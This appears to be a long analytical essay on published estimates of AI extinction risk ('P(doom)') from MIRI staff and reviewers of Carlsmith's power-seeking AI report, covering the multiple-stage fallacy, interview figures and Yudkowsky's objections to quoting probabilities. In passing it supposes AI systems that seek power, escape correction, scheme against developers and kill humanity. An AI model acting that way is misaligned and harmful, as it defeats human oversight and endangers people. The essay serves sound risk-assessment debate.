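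Soares and Carlsmith made opposite predictions about warning shots, which are serious but survivable AI disasters. Soares expected few of them, because he thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would need to be only slightly more capable to kill everyone. He also expected people to waste any that did occur. As evidence, he cited the coronavirus pandemic, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks. He said it hadn't led governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which experiments make pathogens more dangerous.

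Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but noted that the public had reacted strongly to much smaller nuclear accidents. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's computing clusters. Soares conceded that this might be enough to change people's minds, but thought an AI was unlikely to be capable of killing that many people and still be stopped. Carlsmith had some sympathy for that view and was already considering a higher probability for his fifth premise.

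Carlsmith suggested that the gap came from many differences rather than a single belief. He gave more weight than Soares to fairly optimistic values for many variables at once, including the ease of alignment, the speed of progress, human competence and the possibility that the whole discussion is confused. Soares gave probabilities above 90% to several premises that Carlsmith substantially doubted, and together those doubts lowered Carlsmith's overall estimate.

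One reader was disappointed by how little the exchange settled, and said that much of the disagreement seemed to come from different views about inner alignment (whether an AI ends up with the goals its training was meant to give it). This reader found Soares's and Yudkowsky's picture plausible but couldn't see how anyone could be more than 95% sure of it. Most of the evidence was analogies, intuitions and toy models of systems that nobody yet knew how to build. That is a good objection to the two 95% figures, but it gives less support to a 5% estimate, which also requires a lot of confidence about how such systems would behave.

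### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares believed that Carlsmith's method had pushed the answer down, regardless of the facts about AI. Yudkowsky had made this complaint in 2016, in *the multiple stage fallacy*, about a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave each a 50% chance. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, which Silver reported as 2%. After Trump passed the first four stages, Silver's method gave him a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

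Yudkowsky identified three errors that tend to occur together. People don't update far enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make anything look unlikely. He thought the last error was especially dangerous for people who have read about overconfidence, because a correct answer may require assigning probabilities of 90% or more to several stages in a row.

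A made-up example shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a candidate is an exceptional campaigner, who passes each of six stages with 95% probability. Otherwise the candidate is ordinary and passes each with 30% probability. Before the race starts, the chance of passing any particular stage is

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.495.

A forecaster who multiplies that figure by itself six times gets 1.5%. The correct answer is

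0.3 × 0.95⁶ + 0.7 × 0.3⁶ = 0.22,

or 22%, about fifteen times as much. Each success is evidence that the candidate is exceptional, so the chance of passing the next stage rises from 50% to 67%, then to 83%, 91%, 94% and 95%. Multiplying is still the right method, but these are the numbers to multiply.

Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5% estimate mostly reflected the method of multiplying the probabilities of several steps. He argued that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain by giving every step a probability of about 50% will end up near 1 in 64 (1.6%) with six steps and near 1 in 8 (12.5%) with three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two values, 4.4%.

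Carlsmith had anticipated some of this in an appendix, which includes versions of the argument that list ways for humanity to be fine, with a total probability of about 95%. Soares answered that these versions give humanity several independent ways to survive, so moderate probabilities still push the result toward safety. He wanted an argument in which *survival* needs several things to go right. For example, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If these had probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% respectively, the chance of survival would be 22.5%. Soares said these weren't his own numbers, though the implied risk of 77.5% is very close to his estimate.

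Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival strictly needs all three. People might survive a short timeline, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. He also argued more broadly that some claims really are conjunctions, so it is right to multiply the probabilities of their parts. One example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. A good breakdown has as many steps as the claim contains, and makes any common cause, such as a candidate's unusual skill, a separate premise. "AI arrives", "alignment is hard" and "we fail and die" seemed to him to be separate claims that the argument needs.

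The opposite charge can also be made. People often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, though added detail can only make it less probable. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith warned that stating an argument in very few premises can hide how much it assumes. In the discussion under his draft, one commenter argued that an estimate of 95% is bolder than one of 5%, because most events as specific as an AI takeover don't happen. Another noted that good forecasters often split questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

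Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the multiple stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman answered that he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up. He still considers such models useful because they force people to think through the steps. In a reply to Yudkowsky's post, he asked for more examples of how the approach performs before anyone calls it a fallacy. *multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki version of Yudkowsky's text, is worded more cautiously, referring to a "purported" fallacy and an "alleged" problem.

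Kaufman's request was fair, since one failed forecast about Trump and one untested estimate about cryonics don't establish a general bias. But the arithmetic shows that the bias is possible, and Soares's drop from 77% to 69% is a small, real example of it.

But the fallacy can't explain most of the difference between Soares's and Carlsmith's estimates. Carlsmith doubted that catastrophes outside his premises made up more than half of the total risk, so counting them would at most double his 5%. To reach even 50% while keeping his 65% for timing, he would need to raise the other two premises of the short version from 35% and 20% to about 88% each. To raise them that far, he would have to change his views of AI and human competence, as well as condition the probabilities better.

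### The dispute over Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%

The same argument arose again over a philosophy blogger's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The blogger, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, put the probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He listed five things that could prevent it and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed.

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk that remains |
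|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training happens to produce aligned AI | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog called 2.6% an insane level of risk, higher than a person's chance of dying in a car accident. He put the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%. He also addressed the multiple-stage fallacy, saying that he had conditioned on the earlier failures and that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

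Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that Bentham's Bulldog had intended to condition each estimate on the earlier steps but hadn't done so. The third row assumes that ordinary training has already failed to produce an aligned AI, yet Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism at that point included steering the AI's drives with reinforcement learning, which is part of ordinary training. Harms considered this double counting. He also objected to taking an "outside view" of each step. Giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of the next century, for example, implies a 63% risk of extinction, even though no single year's estimate looks alarming.

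Harms preferred just two stages, whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether it turns out fine if they do. Reducing Bentham's Bulldog's estimate to these stages is a useful test of it, because his numbers imply a 97% chance that superintelligence, once built, doesn't lead to this kind of catastrophe. Two successive 70% chances of alignment succeeding, each modest on its own, combine to 91%. If he would hesitate to say 97% when asked directly, some of his numbers must be wrong, though the test can't show which ones.

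Harms next argued that five things must all happen for a near miss to save everyone: the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less permanently. At 80% each, an illustrative figure he took from Bentham's Bulldog, the chance is about one in three, well below the 60% in the table. Multiplying steps lowered the chance of rescue here, just as it had lowered the risk of catastrophe before. This is close to what Soares had asked of Carlsmith, and it works only if people question equally strictly, on both sides, whether each step is really necessary.

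Bentham's Bulldog's 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence includes a global ban, which MIRI wants, so Harms saw that part of his optimism as agreement. The main difference is over the risk of catastrophe if somebody does build it, which Bentham's Bulldog puts at 2.9% and Soares puts at 90% for AI that arrives by 2070. Harms didn't give a figure of his own, but thought that anyone who put this risk below 5% was overconfident or uninformed. He guessed that Yudkowsky would be at about 99% if there were no breakthroughs in alignment first, and added that Yudkowsky doesn't stand behind any such number.

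### How the report's other reviewers answered

Carlsmith published twelve reviews with probabilities, including Soares's. The reviewers commented on the same argument, so their answers are easier to compare than most P(doom) figures. The last column below is each person's overall estimate divided by their probability that APS systems become feasible by 2070. This calculation assumes that the catastrophe can't happen without such systems.

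| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 | Catastrophe, if they are feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | over 77% | about 90% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 16% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| *Joe Carlsmith (2021)* | 65% | 5% | 8% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% |
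| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

Soares gave the highest of the twelve estimates, and the median was a little under 3%. Kokotajlo, who did not work at MIRI, came within a few points of him on the conditional figure. Kokotajlo shared the worry about multiple stages and did not simply multiply his six numbers, which would have given 44% rather than the 65% he reported.

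Reviewers who expected powerful AI soon were not always pessimistic. Both anonymous reviewers were more confident than Soares that such systems would be feasible by 2070, but thought catastrophe very unlikely. Wallace's estimate of 2% is low largely because he gave the technology only a 10% chance of being feasible by then, rather than because he was optimistic about alignment. Assuming the technology arrives, his estimate is higher than Levinstein's and Nanda's.

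The low estimates had different causes. Thorstad gave a 0.1% probability to the premise that aligned systems are much harder to build, and wanted a stronger argument that AI would seek power at all. The software engineer thought alignment would probably be hard (80%), but gave only a 10% chance to trillion-dollar failures, expecting warning signs to lead people to fix the problem. Aschenbrenner thought the values of AI systems that escaped correction would probably be only subtly wrong, and might even be better than human ones. One strong doubt at any step was enough for a low total, while Soares had to reject all of these doubts to reach his estimate. This pattern would appear if the argument really is a conjunction, but also if the format made it easy to find a step to doubt.

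Lifland, a forecaster, accepted much of Soares's criticism of the format. He thought that asking how catastrophe happens, instead of how humanity reaches safety, biases people toward low numbers. His own estimate was still lower than Soares's, at 30%, or 35% to 40% for an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way.

Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask for reviews, so these twelve people aren't a random sample. An academic economist also reviewed the report but, according to Carlsmith's page of reviews, declined to make the review public in the same format. Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023, so the reviews were not all written at the same time.

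Kokotajlo also said that people should defer at least a little to the pessimists. Carlsmith had suggested to Soares a similar calculation, which multiplies the probability that AGI arrives by 2070 by the probability that MIRI is right about what follows. Someone who shares Carlsmith's 65% for timing and gives Soares's 90% a 20% chance of being right gets 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 12%, from that possibility alone, which is more than twice Carlsmith's original estimate.

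## Figures given in podcasts, interviews and press reports

The highest probabilities linked to MIRI come from remarks to journalists and podcast hosts. Each interviewer asks a different question, often without specifying the event or time span, and other outlets then paraphrase the answer. Carlsmith's reviewers, by contrast, all answered the same written questions.

The table lists figures that MIRI's current staff have given in interviews or that others have attributed to them. "None" means the figure came with no time span or condition.

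| Speaker | When and where | Figure | Event | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Date unknown; a reporter's memory, in print since September 2025 | 99.5% | AI kills the reporter | None | None |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Date unknown; an online list | Over 95% | "Doom" | None | None |
| Nate Soares | Summer 2025; newspaper interview | At least 95% | Humanity dies out | None | The world stays on its present course |
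| Nate Soares | October 2025; radio interview | No percentage, but close to even odds or higher | AI kills a person born that day | Until the end of high school | None |
| Harlan Stewart | Early 2026; podcast | 60% to 90% | Superintelligence kills everyone | None | None |
| Harlan Stewart | Same podcast | Over 90% | Disaster | None | Somebody builds superintelligence with current methods |
| Harlan Stewart | Same podcast | 75% | The future holds less value than the past | A couple of decades | None |
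| Malo Bourgon | May 2026; podcast | 75% or more on some days, 25% on others | Things go "really poorly" | None | Somebody builds sufficiently intelligent systems |
| Nate Soares | October 2026; podcast | Over 50% | Humans are no longer around | Ten years | None |

Every figure entirely above 90% either depends on a condition, such as the use of current methods, or was made public without context. Only Stewart's 60% to 90% and Soares's "over 50%" for the next ten years clearly account for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence.

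### Yudkowsky's 99.5% and "over 95%"

The 99.5% figure rests on one journalist's memory. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile published the week before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, opens with the reporter's first meeting with Yudkowsky, who put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%. The reporter doesn't date the meeting, so the remark could be from 2025 or years earlier. People tend to round numbers they only half remember, so the extra half point is some evidence that Yudkowsky said it, though it doesn't clarify what he meant.

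The remark makes little sense if taken literally as an overall probability. AI can kill the reporter only if somebody builds a lethal AI within the reporter's lifetime. A figure of 99.5% leaves half a percentage point for everything that could prevent this, including an international ban, a long technical delay, a solution to alignment and the reporter dying of something else first. The chance of dying from ordinary causes would alone exceed half a percentage point within a few years. Yudkowsky was therefore probably either speaking loosely or assuming that nobody stops AI development, which is also the condition in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If he was assuming that, the figure is close to Harms's guess that Yudkowsky would be at about 99% if no breakthrough in alignment came first.

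The "over 95%" figure is harder to assess. It is Yudkowsky's entry on a widely read online list of P(doom) values. About three-quarters of the people listed have a date next to their number, but Yudkowsky's entry has no date and no note on which event or time span he had in mind. No interview, recording or post in which he gives this figure seems to have been found, so its original source is unknown. It may be someone's cautious summary of his general outlook.

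The "over 95%" figure also adds nothing to the 99.5%, since anyone who believes 99.5% also believes "over 95%". Three numbers have now been attributed to Yudkowsky, including the 99.999% that Hinton gave and Yudkowsky rejects. The odds at 99.999% are more than 5,000 times the odds at 95%. None of the three numbers comes from a text in which Yudkowsky explains what it refers to.

### Soares's "at least 95%" and the book tour

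In the summer of 2025, The Times of London asked Soares about reports that AI able to think like a human could arrive within a year, and that superintelligence might follow. Soares put the risk at "at least 95%". Other outlets repeated the figure but gave different accounts of what it measures.

The version published by the Russian state news agency TASS, *Ex-Google, Microsoft engineer says risk of humanity's demise due to AI*, first gives 95% as the probability of humanity's demise, but later gives the same number for a scenario in which AI begins to see humanity as a nuisance. These are different events, and "nuisance" doesn't sound like Soares, who usually argues that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people and would kill them as a side effect of using the planet's resources.

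*AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), a report from an Armenian news site, makes the estimate conditional on current trends continuing. It quotes Soares as seeing "almost no chance of avoiding doom" unless the world changes course. Its headline omits the condition, as does the headline of Komersant Ukrainian's *Artificial intelligence will destroy humanity with a 95% probability*, which turns the estimate into a flat prediction. That report gives the quotation as "almost no chance of avoiding death" and Geoffrey Hinton's first name as "Jeffrey", presumably because the interview was translated out of English and back.

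All three reports come from one interview, so they count as one piece of evidence. The two that quote Soares at length give the same condition, so the safest reading is "at least 95% unless the world changes course". Both also present Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three AI companies as sharing Soares's view, citing their signatures on a statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The statement contains no probability, and Hinton's public estimate is 10% to 20%.

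Soares then spent the autumn promoting the book, mostly without giving numbers. When Wired interviewed both authors in September, each said he expected superintelligence to kill him, but neither gave a percentage.

Later that month, Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed other people's estimates in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, on a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Jon Bateman, the host, mentioned figures from 10% to 50%. Soares replied that nobody would keep a bridge open if it had a 25% chance of collapsing. He added that he thought 25% or 30% was too low an estimate of the chance of everyone dying, but didn't give his own figure.

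Soares was blunter in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, an October 2025 interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast. He said that building superintelligence any time soon, with anything like modern methods, would be "a death sentence", and that a good outcome would greatly surprise him. When Greenberg asked whether he lived in fear of AI killing him and everyone he loved, Soares answered that he expected it to, though he didn't always feel afraid. He also thought that AI company leaders who put the risk at 25% to 50% were estimating too low, which implies that his own overall probability was above 50%.

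But Soares also told Bateman, "I'm not here saying we're going to die." He had just described how governments banned the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and he hoped they would respond to his warning in the same way. The two remarks are compatible, because a person who puts the overall risk at 70% expects to die but doesn't think the outcome is settled.

The nearest thing to a number from the tour is a comparison. According to RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025), an interview summary from New Zealand's public broadcaster, Soares thought it a good bet that someone born that day was more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. Suppose that nine in ten children would finish school if AI killed nobody, and call the probability that AI kills the child first *p*. The comparison is true if

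*p* > 0.9 × (1 − *p*),

which means that *p* has to be above about 47%, over a span of roughly 18 years. The summary is RNZ's paraphrase, though, and Soares may only have wanted a vivid way to say that the danger is large and close.

### "More than 50%" within a decade

Soares seems to have given only one percentage with a definite deadline in an interview. He gave it in October 2026 on a podcast hosted by Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic. *Ex–Google engineer hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that Thompson asked whether Soares saw more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years. Soares put it at "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", and added that this was "how it looks to me".

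Thompson chose the threshold, the deadline and the event in that estimate, and Soares only agreed, so Soares's answer is compatible with both 51% and 90%. "We don't have a decade" most naturally refers to extinction, because Thompson had asked whether humans would still exist, but on its own it could also mean that superintelligence, or the last chance to stop it, is less than ten years away. "How it looks to me" suggests an inside view, although Thompson didn't ask how much weight Soares gives to people who disagree.

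Tech Times UK reported that Soares believes there is a greater-than-50% chance that AI "will cause human extinction within the next decade". This fairly combines Thompson's question with Soares's answer, but it makes the remark sound more formal and reads as though Soares had defined the event himself.

Both outlets also emphasized that Soares doesn't save for retirement. This is weak evidence for the ten-year figure. He stopped paying into his pension account about a decade ago, long before he gave this estimate, and retirement saving depends on what someone expects several decades ahead.

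In the same interview, Soares said of extinction, "I don't think it's inevitable," and that he does everything he can to stop it. That fits a figure of "more than 50%", which can leave almost half the probability for survival. It may seem harder to square with "at least 95%" a year earlier, but the two figures assume different things and cover different periods, and a short calculation shows how both could be true. Leaving aside other ways for AI to kill everyone,

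P(extinction within ten years) = P(superintelligence within ten years) × P(extinction, given that superintelligence arrives).

If the last term is 95%, the probability of extinction exceeds 50% when the chance that somebody builds superintelligence within the decade exceeds 0.50 / 0.95, or about 53%. The calculation also assumes that extinction happens within that decade. Soares would probably accept that, since he told Thompson that a real AI would likely act faster than the one in his book, which escapes and eventually releases a virus.

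This shows that the two figures are compatible, but it does not show that Soares reasoned this way. In the newspaper interview, he gave the 95% figure on the assumption that the world stays on its present course, which is not quite the same as assuming that superintelligence arrives. He also gave no probability that it would arrive within ten years. In the autumn of 2025 he told Bateman that superintelligence could come that year or take ten years, and that it probably wouldn't take 20. He told Greenberg that he could tell stories in which it took less than two years and stories in which it took 12. Those remarks are consistent with a 53% chance within a decade, but they don't imply it.

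The required chance of arrival changes surprisingly little with other assumptions about how deadly superintelligence would be:

| Extinction, if superintelligence arrives | Chance of arrival within ten years that gives 50% |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 50.3% |
| 95% | 52.6% |
| 90% | 55.6% |
| 75% | 66.7% |

Soares's answers to Carlsmith in 2021 implied a 90% risk that superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built. Someone with that view would need to think superintelligence only three percentage points more likely to arrive within ten years to give the same ten-year figure as someone who puts the conditional risk at 95%. So among people who think superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, a ten-year figure mainly reflects when they expect it to arrive, and is a poor guide to whether they put the conditional risk at 90% or 99.5%.

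In the example, superintelligence has a 52.6% chance of arriving within the decade and a 95% chance of wiping out humanity if it does, which leaves humanity a 50% chance of surviving the decade. Of those 50 percentage points, 47.4 come from nobody building superintelligence in that time and only 2.6 from humanity building it and surviving. Soares likewise told Greenberg that most of his hope comes from humanity backing off.

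### Harlan Stewart and Malo Bourgon

Two other members of MIRI's staff, neither of them a researcher, have given percentages in interviews with published transcripts. Stewart works in communications, and Bourgon, who joined in 2012, is the chief executive.

In *What Dario Amodei Misses in "The Adolescence of Technology"*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Doom Debates, Shapira asked Stewart for his P(doom). Stewart, who was speaking for himself and not for MIRI, gave two figures. He put the overall chance that superintelligence kills everyone at between 60% and 90%. If a superintelligence appeared tomorrow from current methods, he put the chance of disaster at "probably over ninety percent". He gave the overall figure as a range because it was a belief, not a measurement.

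Stewart's answers are consistent. If "disaster" means that everyone dies, and current methods carry at least a 90% risk of it, then an overall probability of 75% implies at most an 83% chance (0.75 / 0.90) that anyone builds superintelligence with those methods. At the bottom of his range, 60%, that limit falls to 67%. Stewart gave the same explanation himself, saying that most of his optimism comes from the possibility that "we won't do that".

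Liron Shapira, the host, then asked for a single number and gave a new definition of doom, that within a couple of decades the future universe holds less value than the past did. Stewart said 75%, the midpoint of his earlier range, although the question now concerned a different event and had a deadline. He may think that the two events are nearly equivalent and that the danger will come soon, or he may just have taken the midpoint. A list that gives only 75% for Stewart would omit the distinction he asked for and his reason for making it.

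Bourgon's answer is the lowest from anyone at MIRI in this period. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Greenberg asked whether he thought it almost certain that things would end really badly if people build sufficiently intelligent AI systems. Bourgon said that on some days he would say "maybe 75% chance, maybe more", and on more optimistic days maybe 25%, with people more than likely finding a way through. He doesn't spend much time refining the number because he considers anything in that range unacceptable.

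Greenberg's question assumed that somebody builds the systems. If Bourgon kept to that assumption, on his better days he gives humanity a 75% chance of coming through superintelligence safely, which is far more hopeful than "a death sentence". But he began by discussing P(doom) in general, and his hope that people can "figure something out" might include deciding not to build it. In that case, the 25% is partly a forecast about politics, and his probability of doom if the systems are built is higher. Greenberg didn't ask which he meant, and it isn't clear from the transcript.

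Bourgon's estimate moves from 25% on a good day to 75% on a bad one, which changes the odds from 1:3 to 3:1, a factor of nine. That is almost as large as the gap between 95% and 99.5%, the two thresholds most often linked with Yudkowsky, where the odds differ by a factor of about 10.5. If other people's estimates are anywhere near as unstable, a single remark to a reporter is a poor record of what someone steadily believes.

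### Misremembered, rounded and second-hand numbers

People often misremember other people's probabilities, even when they follow the subject professionally. Bourgon told Greenberg that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had given Axios a 25% chance of things going really badly, "including human extinction", in November 2025. He appears to have meant an interview that Axios published that September, and its headline quoted Amodei only as saying that things could go "really, really badly". Soares told Greenberg that Amodei gives something like a 5% to 25% chance of AI killing everyone. Amodei's range is usually reported as 10% to 25%, for a catastrophic outcome. Bourgon and Soares both turned a vague disaster into extinction. The New York Times reporter may have remembered Yudkowsky more accurately, but there is no particular reason to assume so.

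Transcripts avoid that problem but have a smaller one, transcription errors. Carnegie's comes with a warning that it was generated by AI and may contain errors. Clearer Thinking's transcript of the Soares interview renders "Moravec's paradox" as "More of X Paradox". Readers will notice a garbled name, but they would have no reason to notice if "fifteen" had become "fifty". Still, a transcript includes the interviewer's question, which readers need to interpret Soares's and Stewart's figures, and they can check it against the recording.

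Rounding to the nearest five points distorts the odds more near 100% than near 50%. A rounded "50%" covers 47.5% to 52.5%, and the odds at those two ends differ by a factor of only 1.2. A rounded "95%" covers 92.5% to 97.5%, where the odds range from about 12 to 1 to 39 to 1, a factor of more than three. Someone whose estimate was 99.5% would have to say 100%. Many speakers avoid this problem by giving a minimum, such as "at least 95%" or "over 90%", but a minimum is easy to mistake for an estimate. The headlines about Soares, for example, dropped "at least" and printed 95%.

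Lists of these figures leave out most of the remaining context. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warns that "doom" has several meanings, but it presents several people's numbers together, mostly without saying which meaning each person had in mind. It gives 99.99% for Roman Yampolskiy, the former MIRI adviser. The online list with Yudkowsky's "over 95%" gives Yampolskiy a range of 99.9% to 99.999999%, and the odds at the two ends differ by a factor of about 100,000. The same list gives a range of 5% to 50% for Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and dates it to May 2025, but the interview it comes from took place in 2011.

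The main danger with Yudkowsky's "over 95%" is that compilers can easily copy it from one list to another, and repeated copying makes it look well established. Ten lists that give the same figure with no known original source would be no better evidence than one.

Dramatic figures also get more press coverage than moderate ones. Within days, Soares's 95% was in headlines in several countries, and a New York Times profile opens with Yudkowsky's 99.5%. The 25% given by Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, appears partway through a long podcast transcript. Someone who knows MIRI only from the news could easily conclude that everyone there gives a figure above 90%.

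## Why MIRI researchers seldom give a number

Yudkowsky deliberately avoids stating a P(doom) because he thinks trading such numbers gets in the way of understanding the problem. He gave his reasons in a thread on X, which the LessWrong writer Raemon reposted on 22 August 2025 as *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*.

### Yudkowsky's five objections

Yudkowsky says he spent two decades yelling at people to stop swapping made-up AI timelines at parties, and that just as they seemed to be listening, they began swapping P(doom) instead. He finds P(doom) a little less absurd than timelines as a marker of identity, but thinks it fills the same psychological role.

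He objects, to begin with, that a useful probability has to depend on what people do.

He also points out that people with the same number may have very different models of the world. Suppose Ben and Carla both say 50%. Ben is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but thinks governments have an even chance of banning it in time. Carla is sure that nobody will ban it, but thinks researchers have an even chance of aligning it. They would conclude from their numbers that they agree, even though Ben should campaign for a ban and Carla should work on alignment.

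The third objection best explains why Yudkowsky gives so few figures. He wrote that forcing the mind to express its intuitions as probabilities "may do violence to your own mind", so he avoids doing it. He already held this view in a 2008 essay that came up in the discussion, where he wrote that "Numbers should come from numbers" and advised against using non-numerical procedures to produce what look like numerical probabilities.

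One commenter under Raemon's post had often seen Yudkowsky make this claim but had never seen him defend it at length. The commenter thought numbers had obvious advantages, since they are clearer than words and people can compare them. Another replied that a probability is like an average, which shows little about the data behind it. This second commenter avoids putting numbers in LessWrong posts because about half the comments will then be about the number.

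Soares's answers to Carlsmith support both commenters. He divided the argument in two ways and got 77% and 69%, an inconsistency he could not have noticed if he had written only "very likely". But he thought both figures were too low, and people now quote the 77% as his estimate.

Yudkowsky's fourth complaint is that most people lack the elementary training in calibration and prediction markets needed to give a meaningful answer. (A person is well calibrated if about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen, and so on for other probabilities.) This is a good reason not to demand a number from strangers, but a weak reason for MIRI's leaders to withhold one, since they have thought about calibration for years.

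Finally, he compares the social role of P(doom) to "some sort of weird astrological sign", and he says this puts pressure on people when they should be thinking about the underlying questions. King had made a similar complaint in *Stop talking about p(doom)*. A pseudonymous commenter, 1a3orn, added that people at each extreme often say those at the other should be ignored. Someone else said the term is popular because it is short enough for a tweet or a shouted conversation at a party.

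Some people with much lower estimates dislike the question too. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave 9% in his review of Carlsmith's report but has since declined to give an interviewer a number. He wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and thought the habit of asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more important than they are.

### The question Yudkowsky would rather ask

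As a replacement, Yudkowsky suggested asking, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?"

MIRI has written in far more detail about what should be done than about P(doom). *The Problem* calls for an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control over what people need to build it, until somebody can make it alignable. That could take several generations of researchers. MIRI says oversight by the United States and a few close allies would not be enough.

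The answers can also reveal more than a percentage. One commenter replied that if AGI needs models several orders of magnitude larger than those of 2025, survival requires at least a permanent global halt, enforced by a treaty between China and the United States, but that perhaps no policy would be enough if somebody could build AGI by adapting an existing model with a training run costing under $50 million. For this person, survival depends heavily on how expensive AGI is to build.

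But the question has problems too. 1a3orn, who also dislikes P(doom), asked whether Yudkowsky meant the policy of the United Nations, American regulators or the people running the top AI labs. 1a3orn also thought the answer depends on a person's model of AI just as much as a P(doom) does, so the question may be better for building coalitions than for finding out why people disagree. Another commenter argued that if any of 13 different policies would work, none of them is necessary, so it would make more sense to ask for a minimal *sufficient* policy.

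The most serious difficulty is that the question depends on an unstated probability. A commenter asked whether a policy that "would prevent extinction" has to reduce the risk to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Raemon guessed roughly the background risk of nuclear war. Someone else remembered Yudkowsky saying he would accept any solution with a risk of 50% or less, but couldn't find the source.

The minimum policy that would "prevent" catastrophe can depend on the threshold chosen. Someone might think that a five-year pause would cut the risk from 90% to 60%, a treaty among the leading AI powers would cut it to 30%, and a permanent worldwide ban would cut it to 5%. For that person, the minimum policy is the treaty if "prevent" means a risk of 50% or less, and the ban if it means 10% or less. Identifying the minimum policy therefore requires at least rough probabilities.

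One reader considered this pedantic, arguing that someone who asks what it would take to fix a door doesn't want to hear that a new hinge has a certain probability of fixing it. Another replied that the problem is more like asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for the next 50 years. The second comparison seems closer, since even MIRI's preferred ban could fail.

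### Reasons to give a figure anyway

Some commenters thought Yudkowsky should answer the original question. One argued that anyone working to prevent AI takeover needs a rough prediction of how likely it is. This commenter constantly thinks about how the risk changes if AI systems scheme against their developers, or if a responsible company has a three-year lead. Another comment called it "crazy" never to give a bottom-line estimate when discussing takeover, especially for someone with opinions as strong as Yudkowsky's, which the commenter considered overconfident.

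According to that comment, the most valuable numbers are also probabilities of a bad outcome given particular facts about misalignment and a particular strategy for reducing the risk. This is close to what Yudkowsky means by action-conditional doom. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether he should publish such numbers, and his critics have the better argument. Stating the conditions and adding a short explanation would meet his first two objections, and he can hardly claim a lack of training. His worry about distorting his own intuitions still applies, but giving a wide range would reduce it.

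Similarly, Raemon proposed that most people should give a range and at least separate the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from their overall estimate. Harlan Stewart did both on Doom Debates a few months later.

A critic of this proposal replied that developers will have moved on to other techniques by the time they build superintelligence, so the conditional figure could greatly overstate the risk. The critic also predicted that people would quote such figures as unconditional forecasts. Reporters had already done this that summer with Soares's "at least 95%", leaving the condition out of their headlines.

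*In partial defence of p(doom)* also argues for using the number, but only to sort people roughly. For example, an answer under 1% from someone who develops AI at a leading company suggests that the person doesn't know the arguments, while 80% suggests skipping them and discussing what someone in that job should do. It concedes that the number isn't very useful between two people who already know the basics. Shapira, who asks his guests on Doom Debates for a P(doom), also thinks the answer gives only about one bit of information. He still finds that bit useful, because over a third of his guests either dispute the question or give a figure below 10% or above 90%.

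### What MIRI's words imply

MIRI usually expresses its pessimism in words, and some of them imply a probability more precisely than others.

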